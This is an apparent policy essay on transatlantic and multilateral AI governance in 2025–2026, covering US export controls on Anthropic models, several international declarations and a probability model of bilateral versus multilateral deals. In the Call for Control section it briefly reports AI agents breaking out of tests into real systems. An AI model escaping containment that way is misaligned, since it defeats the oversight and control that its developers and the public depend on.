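By November the US wanted a broader text on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Some European governments asked for objective criteria because they feared that vague definitions would let the US introduce restrictions and expect its allies to follow. They had the Biden chip rule in mind, according to Key4biz. The Commission also wanted a note explaining that in the EU "superintelligence" meant artificial intelligence, to keep the text consistent with the AI Act.

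On 11 November, the EU's member states gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate. The US, the UK and eight other countries signed the declaration without the EU on 15 November (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including "pro-innovation policy frameworks", which had worried Brussels. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* reported that the EU was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

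Britain could sign at once because it didn't need the agreement of 27 governments. The EU's slower procedure gave its members time to object, but it also meant that others had settled the text before the ceremony.

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, while the EU was completing its entry into Pax Silica, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

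Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Biden's chip rule had at least distinguished allies from rivals, but this order treated users in Germany the same as users in Russia.

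In a letter that Reuters obtained, Lutnick justified the controls by citing the danger that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Spies could also reach the models through accounts opened in other countries, such as Germany. But the administration was also in a political dispute with Anthropic. Trump had called the company "woke" and told federal agencies to stop using its products, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether the dispute had motivated the controls. The government's treatment of OpenAI soon afterwards suggests that the models' abilities mattered as well.

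European officials protested against the ban and then negotiated. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). She raised the ban with the administration and spoke to Anthropic, and an EU official discussed it in Washington in the week the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*). The EU was promising to cooperate on access to AI technology while its companies were shut out of two leading models. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

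The department allowed access for some trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the use of a model, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported, and it still isn't clear whether those laws allow this. Until a court or Congress decides, a commerce secretary could send another such letter to any American developer.

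### Who gets the next model early?

The administration also influenced access without a directive. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

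In July CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of organisations that get their cybersecurity models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts the denial with the June directive and the request to OpenAI. In September Altman confirmed to Axios (2026) that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release. He said the process was voluntary, but added that "we of course did it."

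US restrictions on releasing AI models abroad make the AI Act less useful to the EU as a source of information. If Washington keeps a model off the EU market for a month, the European AI Office has no clear right to examine it during that month. European hospitals and banks also have no clear right to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The UK, whose testers lost access for a time, has the same problem and lacks the EU's legal powers.

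### "Managed interdependence"

The Atlantic Council and CERRE study calls this kind of relationship "managed interdependence", marked by "asymmetric leverage and ad hoc bargaining rather than strategic alignment". The EU and the US depend on each other because Europe needs American chips and models, and American chipmakers need ASML's machines. They negotiate a deal for each dispute instead of agreeing a shared policy that would also settle later ones. According to the study, unless the two sides cooperate in a more structured way, they risk drifting into managed interdependence. The events of June 2026 suggest that they had already moved partway towards it.

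The US has more leverage than Europe partly because its restrictions take effect faster. The US shut off two models in a day. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, American customers would feel the effects over months or years, and ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe. According to Alemanno's *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, American providers also control around 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European providers control 15%. Alemanno argues that Europe can't make everything itself and should aim to choose its dependencies and shape their terms.

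The American case is that the danger is real and that Europe has been slow to face it. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". He defended the limits on models as a way to protect "friends and partners around the world" from attacks they might otherwise suffer. The Atlantic Council accepts that exported AI technology often leaks to countries such as China. It also accepts that EU members disagree about how far to treat China as a threat, so an administration that waited for a common European position might wait a long time.

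Europeans have begun to describe the US in similar terms. In Paris in December 2026, von der Leyen named the US alongside China as a country that had limited access to advanced technology (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). The security argument is strong for chips that might reach the Chinese army but much weaker for an order that treated every ally as a suspect. The European complaint about unequal bargaining is hard to answer when it concerns that order. The complaint is less convincing about Pax Silica, where the EU negotiated assurances before it joined and could withhold its signature in November.

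The restrictions also give Europe a reason to buy less from the US, which American officials say they don't want. In June, a week before Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, Puzder criticised European attempts to "decouple" from American technology and urged Europe to take America's side in its "AI war" with China (Dawn's *Envoy warns EU to side with US in ‘AI war’ with China* (2026)).

The Atlantic Council considers a grand agreement on AI unrealistic for now. It recommends regular talks to avoid surprises, joint planning for security risks, and cooperation on chips that starts with older types, where both sides want to stop China from flooding the market. Regular talks might have given European governments some warning of the June directive and a way to get their hospitals and banks onto the list of trusted partners, though they wouldn't have prevented the directive.

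## What has happened to multilateral AI agreements since 2025?

None of the multilateral AI forums that existed at the end of 2024 has formally closed. Governments have kept meeting and signing agreements, sometimes in much larger numbers than before. But the US has not joined most of the texts on how AI should be governed, and all the new declarations are voluntary.

| Text or vote | Date | US | EU | UK |
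|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | From September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN vote on a scientific panel | February 2026 | Against | No vote of its own; European countries voted for | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign at launch |
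| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Did not sign | Not listed | Signed, on the Dutch government's list |

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including China, India, Japan and Canada, signed the closing statement, as did the EU and the African Union. The US and the UK did not sign it.

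The signatories agreed to widen access to AI, to keep it safe and trustworthy, to study its effects on jobs and energy use, and to coordinate on governance. They noted the voluntary safety commitments from the earlier summits but assigned no one to check compliance.

In a speech at the summit, US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained that foreign governments were putting pressure on American technology companies, criticised the EU's rules on platforms and data protection, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. He did not reject all international rules, but he wanted them to foster AI rather than strangle it.

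Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. Some observers thought ministers simply didn't want to offend Trump.

Refusing to sign had no legal consequences for either government because the statement was not binding. But it broke with the first two summits, where the US, the EU and the UK had all backed the main text.

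### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit a year later, and nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China, the UK and the EU. The US also endorsed it, even though Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the summit the day before it came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The US could do both because the declaration contains so few governance measures. It covers access to computing power, skills, energy efficiency, AI in science, and secure and trustworthy AI. The joint projects it describes are voluntary and non-binding. On safety, the governments relied largely on voluntary measures by industry, and no one promised to test models before release.

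The number of signatories has roughly tripled since the Bletchley Declaration, while the subject has widened from dangerous models to almost any economic benefit AI might bring. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much governments agree. A text that both the US and China can sign after a year of trade disputes probably leaves out whatever they disagree about.

The summits' scientific work has continued with less American support. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a regular report on the risks of advanced AI, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The US backed the first edition, in January 2025, but not the second, in February 2026.

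### The network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has kept the US as a member by narrowing its task. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The US had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

The new name describes work that governments can share without agreeing on regulation. For example, an American and a French tester can disagree about the AI Act and still want to know why the same model scores 40% in one laboratory and 55% in another.

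The network's joint tests were already going in this direction. In the second, published in June 2025, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people had to check the automatic graders' work. The third, a month later, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The US, though a member of the network, was not among the listed participants.

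The network works only on measurement. With a common method, two governments can agree that a model gives an amateur real help with a step in making a pathogen, but the network has no role in deciding whether the developer should hold the model back. Each government would have to decide that separately.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still the only binding agreement in the table. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. Signing doesn't make a country a party, though, and no country ratified the convention in 2025.

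The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification comes in September 2026 or later, the convention cannot take effect before January 2027.

The European Parliament consented in 2026 to the EU ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the Council of the EU still has to take the formal decision. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so if it ratified first, four more ratifications would be needed, at least three of them from members such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

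A party would have to report to the other parties within two years, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention. It could leave by giving three months' notice.

Nothing in Trump's policy suggests that he will submit the convention to the Senate, but it can take effect without the US.

### The G7 changes the subject

The G7 has also kept the US involved, mostly by shifting its discussions to the economic benefits of AI. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity. They promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help small companies adopt it, and deal with its demand for energy. They did not add new duties for developers.

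The 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct gained a reporting system. Since early 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The system has continued under the new US administration, probably because companies answer the questions themselves and no government has to act on the answers.

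France held the G7 presidency in 2026. In November, the signatories of France's Paris Call said their text built on the G7's AI meeting at Evian and on the Hiroshima process.

### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel of 40 experts assesses evidence on AI's risks and benefits but can't make rules. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

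The US objected more strongly as the plan became real. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China and America's European allies, voted in favour, and only the US and Paraguay voted against.

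The panel went ahead and released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel will need their help because the companies hold most of the evidence on how new models behave, and it cannot require them to share it.

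Two days later, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American developers, were asking the UN for much of what the US government opposed.

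### The Call for Control

The most ambitious text of 2026 came out on the same day as the panel's brief. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched it at the UN in response to AI agents breaking out of tests and into real systems that summer. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

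The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

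In their first request, the leaders called for "mandatory" testing, but they addressed companies and did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of that.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also favoured that model, under the UN. But he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, the Greek site InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports, citing Politico. He and Støre also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. They wanted to draw in the US and China later, and a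 text without a pause gives both one less reason to refuse.

Neither had signed by the launch, nor had the UK, France, Italy or Poland. The ten members of the International Network, which test models together, split evenly on whether to ask for an international institution. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed, while France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US didn't.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misread the problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that those companies could carry on during the years it would take to negotiate a global agreement. He wanted the EU and the US to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. His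 point about time is strong, but his remedy also depends on Washington because most of those companies are American.

### Trump and Burnham at the General Assembly

Trump told the General Assembly the day after the launch that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", and he again called AI concerns a "hoax", according to The Journal (2026). He also said the technology would bring challenges, as every major new technology does.

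Hours later Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue this. The G20 includes the US, China and the EU, so it has the members that the Call for Control lacked.

In a report from London carried by the Armenian site mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said Burnham wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, thought that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the process if they could.

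### The Paris Call

Britain seems to have taken the risk by November. Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in person and by video, and published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening.

Accounts differ on which governments signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Dutch government's list is probably more reliable, since the Netherlands is a signatory. The EU is on neither list, although von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier.

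Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, but the US didn't sign the text. China, Google and Meta didn't either. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, as did Mistral.

The signatories promised more than those of the Call for Control, mainly in three areas.

- **Evaluation.** They will set up a common framework for testing frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and keep them in a public repository.
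- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation "as appropriate", and be able to shut a model down, including during training. Governments recognised the need for clear liability when AI causes large-scale damage.
- **Warnings.** Companies and governments will share information on serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

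The Paris signatories have a better starting point for a repository than the EU-US Trade and Technology Council had, because they identified the renamed International Network as a body that could make test results comparable. But the US belongs to that network and hasn't signed the Call, so American testers could presumably help design the methods without adding their own results to the repository.

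The French campaign group CeSIA said that the Call is too weak. The Call's signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, so a company could test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his G20 plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact". He proposed four principles:

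1. People should stay in control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong.
2. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts should check how well developers manage those risks.
4. AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

The first three are the same in every account. For the fourth, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists safeguards against misuse, while IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* and the Greek site enikos.gr list public benefit. The enikos.gr account summarises Politico's interviews with British officials, ministers and executives.

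The difference may be due to haste. A person who knew about the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team was still working on the principles the weekend before the Monday hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work.

The plan is older than the principles. Liz Kendall, technology secretary until the summer, said that before Burnham became prime minister the government had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. The change of prime minister affected the emphasis on this issue more than the policy.

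Politico's sources described two stages. In the first, Britain would seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. Many of these standards are already being discussed or developed, and UK AISI is due to propose some before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Andrew Strait, who worked on societal resilience at UK AISI until August, thought that fully developed standards would take years. In the second stage, Britain would seek a formal global agreement on regulation, which the sources expected the US, China or both to resist.

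Little is likely to happen in Miami. The US is hosting, officials expected no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate. British officials planned to raise the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expected Burnham to give a speech, with detailed talks only in 2027. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 "would be too late" to agree safeguards, but he hopes to agree them at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

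Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the plan and identifies the same obstacle, that Britain needs the US and China on board. The American position is clearer than China's because Trump has publicly rejected the idea. Politico also quoted a Labour MP who called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

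China's position is less clear. It signed the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the more specific 2023 statement on testing or the Call for Control. Aled Lloyd Owen, of the non-profit Responsible AI, told mitk.am's source that Burnham's appeal gives Xi Jinping a chance to show how far China differs from the Trump administration. If so, China might welcome the Compact as long as it stays general, but become more cautious once independent experts ask to inspect Chinese models.

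The G20 normally works by consensus, but South Africa's summit in November 2025 adopted a leaders' declaration even though the US stayed away. One person close to the British discussions told Politico that something like a "coalition of the willing" would be needed. Britain could probably get such a coalition to agree on a text. It would cover Mistral and Google DeepMind's London laboratories, but the governments that signed would have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic in the US.

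### Which forums lasted

The International Network kept the US involved by narrowing its work to measurement, where American officials want to influence the methods everybody uses. The summits and the G7 did so by broadening their work to growth and adoption, and the leaders stopped asking for anything the Trump administration disliked.

The UN panel, Bengio's report and the two calls of autumn 2026 continued to focus on the risks of frontier AI without American backing. They show that governments can write texts, appoint experts and publish findings without the US, but none of these efforts has yet proved able to get a test result from a company whose government objects. The Paris Call comes closest, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but it was only a few weeks old at the start of December.

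No multilateral AI forum has stopped since 2025. The Trade and Technology Council did stop, but its only members were the US and the EU. The shared plan for testing models before release, which ten countries and the EU backed at Bletchley, has lapsed. The US still tests new models, on its own or with the UK, but no wider group that includes the US has taken the plan further.

### Washington still talks to Beijing

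The Trump administration still seems willing to engage in some AI diplomacy, despite its record at the UN in the same month. On 16 September, Bessent told Axios that the US was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

Four days later, in Manhattan, he proposed that the US and Chinese governments alert each other to AI incidents. The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That probably made the proposal easier to discuss, since the chip dispute could otherwise have dominated the talks.

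Trump met Xi on 24 September, two days after his speech to the General Assembly. The next day the US announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned a further exchange by November.

So the administration accepts that some AI risks cross borders and that it needs to discuss them with a rival, but it rejects giving an international body a say over American companies. The incident channel creates no such body, and either side can stop answering. It's too new for anyone to know whether either government would report an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies.

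Bengio, Altman and the signatories of both calls had all asked for incident reports to be shared, and this is the only item on their lists that the US has offered to China. If an American or Chinese AI agent attacked a hospital in Lyon or Leeds, the new channel would put the US and China in touch, but it would not oblige either of them to tell France or the UK.

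## Why might unstable politics favour bilateral agreements?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing has only two parties. One argument holds that unstable politics will push most cooperation on AI the same way:

1. An agreement among many governments needs all or most of them to want roughly the same thing at the same time.
2. Elections keep changing what governments want, so such moments are rare and short.
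3. Two governments have only each other to satisfy. They can pick a subject that matters to both, settle it quickly and hand the work to agencies whose staff stay on after an election.
4. So when politics is unstable, cooperation moves from large groups to pairs.

Putnam's two-table model supports part of the case for bilateral agreements, since each extra government can only narrow the terms that all will accept. The rest of the case depends on whether agreements between two governments avoid the disruption that elections cause.

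### Who argues for pairs?

Most people who favour bilateral deals on AI make only part of this argument, and they usually leave out the part about elections. Scholefield and colleagues found that some supporters of an AI safety treaty consider a bilateral one more feasible in the short term, though many regard a multilateral treaty as ideal. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, would bring in the US and China first and the EU next. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a similar case, arguing that the Trump administration's "focus on bilateral deal-making" may create "unexpected openings" to work with Beijing on shared risks.

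The Trump administration prefers bilateral agreements on principle. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance "must be local". He hoped that countries' efforts to build up their own AI would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy", and offered them American technology and help with financing. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a recent US partnership with India on digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation", and an agreement with Japan that partly covers critical materials for AI.

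Kratsios would presumably want such deals even if governments never changed. A rise in bilateral deals under Trump is therefore weak evidence that instability causes them, since one administration's preferences would have the same effect. The administration has also not avoided larger groups altogether. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the US and every other G7 country endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

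Others want governments to act jointly as well as in pairs. In November 2024 Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, writing for the German Marshall Fund, recommended that the EU and the US focus on "joint transatlantic initiatives, in addition to bilateral actions". By bilateral actions they mostly meant each side's separate dealings with other countries, such as the US technology dialogues and the EU digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They wanted to combine such efforts, and feared that other countries might otherwise adopt standards that weaken protection for people's rights. They thought this was still possible, although they knew that a new US administration and a more right-wing European Parliament would make it harder, and expected less momentum than in the years of the Trade and Technology Council.

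### Do elections spare pairs?

A bilateral agreement involves fewer governments that could change position, but it depends on both of them. Before the 2024 US election, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* reported that bilateral work on AI, including the Trade and Technology Council, was "in a holding pattern" until the result. It found "considerable progress" at the same time in larger forums such as the G7 and the OECD, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if bilateral agreements coped better with unstable politics.

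According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, cooperation between the US and China on climate depended heavily on support from their leaders and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. China Focus has more confidence in joint research on AI governance, because private foundations can fund it and universities can run it without a diplomatic agreement.

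The argument also assumes that each government has an agency able to keep the work going. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, security services and other bodies with an interest in the planned US-China talks on AI safety, but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American testers would therefore have no obvious counterpart. Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least one to two years building several channels rather than writing a single treaty, so cooperation between only two parties can still be slow.

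Bilateral agreements may last longer if they cover modest subjects. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* suggests that the EU and the US develop public datasets for uses such as medicine and weather forecasting, even while agreement on wider AI policy remains "elusive". American states and EU member states could also work together directly, which would make the projects less dependent on the White House. But this is an argument for modest subjects rather than for bilateral agreements, since ten governments could share weather data as easily as two.

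### An illustration with invented numbers

The argument for bilateral agreements mixes two separate factors, the number of parties and what happens when one leaves. To separate them with a simple calculation, suppose each government independently has a 30% chance of leaving an agreement during the next four years. The 30% is illustrative, not an estimate for any real government.

Suppose each party has a 0.7 probability of staying in a deal, independently of the others. A two-party deal that needs both parties then survives with a probability of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), while a ten-party deal that needs everyone survives with a probability of about 0.03 (0.7¹⁰). On these figures, the case for bilateral deals looks much stronger.

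But a ten-party deal doesn't have to end when one member leaves. If the others carry on, it makes more sense to count how many pairs of governments are still cooperating. Ten governments form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 0.49 probability of remaining linked, so about 22 pairs survive on average. With 45 separate bilateral deals, the average would be the same, but diplomats would have to negotiate 45 texts instead of one.

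The exit rule therefore matters more than the number of parties. A bilateral deal always ends when either side leaves, but a larger group can choose whether its agreement continues after a member leaves. A country can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, while the rest stay bound. The US has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which shows the danger of letting one member stop the whole group from acting.

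An agreement's chance of taking effect also depends on how many governments must ratify it. If each of ten governments has a 70% chance of ratifying a treaty, one that needs all ten has a 3% chance of taking effect, while one that needs any five has a 95% chance. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications and does not yet have them, so real governments must be much slower to ratify than those in the example.

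In practice governments don't decide independently, since an economic crisis, for instance, can unsettle many of them at once. Suppose politics is calm everywhere half the time, when each government has a 10% chance of leaving, and turbulent everywhere the other half, when the chance is 50%. Exits might also spread within a group. Suppose instead that when one leading member leaves a ten-party deal, every other member's chance of leaving rises from 30% to 50%, while separate bilateral deals among the others are unaffected.

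| Pairs still linked, on average, out of 45 | Independent decisions | Calm or turbulent for everyone | Leading member's exit unsettles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-party deal that needs everyone | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| One ten-party deal in which the others carry on | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| 45 bilateral deals | 22 | 24 | 22 |

When turbulence is shared, the 45 bilateral deals and the ten-party deal that continues after members leave both keep about 36 of the 45 pairs of parties covered in calm times and 11 in turbulent ones. Bilateral deals do better only if exits spread, and then by three pairs. If von Borzyskowski and Vabulas are right that exits rarely spread, even that advantage may be small.

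The least realistic assumption is that all links are equally valuable. Most leading developers of frontier models are American, so cooperation with the US gives testers access that no other partner can offer. Suppose that one of the ten governments hosts the developers, that each of its nine links is worth 10 points, and that each of the other 36 links is worth 1. If the host leaves, the group loses 90 of its 126 points, or 71%, whether the ten had signed one agreement or 45. The other nine can keep working together under either form, but their links are worth only 36 points.

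A host with nine bilateral deals can drop some partners and keep others, but if it leaves a joint agreement it leaves all nine. Under Trump, for example, the US might keep its deal with Britain and drop its deal with the EU. A government that expects to be favoured therefore has good reason to prefer a bilateral deal, even if the group as a whole would be worse off.

### What bilateral deals cost

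Allies that compete to be a stronger power's favourite weaken their own bargaining position. In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Carney (2026), warned that "when we only negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness". Countries then accept what the stronger side offers and compete to be the most accommodating. Carney objects to facing a great power alone, not to bilateral deals in general. In the same speech he said Canada had signed 12 trade and security deals in six months and formed new partnerships with China and Qatar.

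AI makes this weakness worse, because the stronger side may control something the other can't get elsewhere, such as an unreleased model. The Atlantic Council reports that Europeans and other partners fear the US could switch off American AI systems to force them into a diplomatic agreement. Kratsios answers that American companies will build AI infrastructure that the buyer owns. Ownership would protect the buyer's access to a data centre better than its access to the next model.

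Larger groups don't necessarily fix the problem, because "managed interdependence" can happen inside them too. The Next Web pointed out that the Commission joined Pax Silica about a fortnight after presenting plans to depend less on foreign technology. Washington had designed the group, and the EU joined it despite having 27 member states behind it.

Separate deals can also produce conflicting standards. Suppose the US and Britain agree that developers should report an AI agent's near misses, while the EU and Japan agree that developers should report only actual harm. A company that sells in all four markets would have to keep two sets of records, and nobody could combine the incident figures. But multilateral bodies cause confusion too. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes the many international efforts on AI, most of them involving large groups, as seemingly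 "confusing, incoherent, or conflicting". Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning that separate treaties on each AI issue could fragment international law, however many countries sign them.

Separate deals waste the most effort in testing. The most sensitive tests need deep access to a model and security clearance, so a government institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Institutes would then have to accept one another's results, as Scholefield and colleagues explain. If Britain accepts American results under a bilateral deal, Canada and Japan must each negotiate the same right, repeat the tests or go without. CSIS warned in 2024 that overlapping international initiatives on AI draw on the same small pool of expert officials. Some repetition is useful, though, since the joint test on Llama exposed differences in method only because several teams ran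 it.

Countries with no frontier developer, chip industry or testing institute lose most from bilateral agreements, because they have little to offer in a negotiation but their hospitals and banks are exposed to the same AI-powered attacks. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on governing AI, which leaves a gap in many parts of the world. That work includes multilateral forums, so a country can join a large group and still not take a real part in its work.

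Critics of the move away from large forums also point to risks that cross borders. A Lawfare commentary on the G7's 2025 AI statement argues that it would be "foolish to neglect or entirely abandon multilateral cooperation to address AI risks". The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme co-led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, proposes a system centred on the UN and says that export controls have left less room for cooperation. China has an interest in that conclusion, since it is the main target of American export controls and has more influence at the UN than in groups that Washington convenes. The point about borders still holds, because an attack from a country outside every deal can reach countries inside one.

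### Starting small and widening

Supporters of bilateral deals can reply that other governments can adopt a deal's text or methods later. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Canada did something like this in June 2025, when it linked its new safety institute and the Canadian developer Cohere to testing protocols that others already used. Canada still had to want to join, but it didn't have to renegotiate the terms.

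Small "minilateral" groups are a middle option between bilateral and broad multilateral agreements, with few enough members that they can choose one another. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge University, describes them as "small, agile and focused networks" and sees them as a way for countries that aren't great powers to bargain together. Carney wants something similar, with different coalitions for different issues, and named AI as a subject on which Canada works with like-minded democracies.

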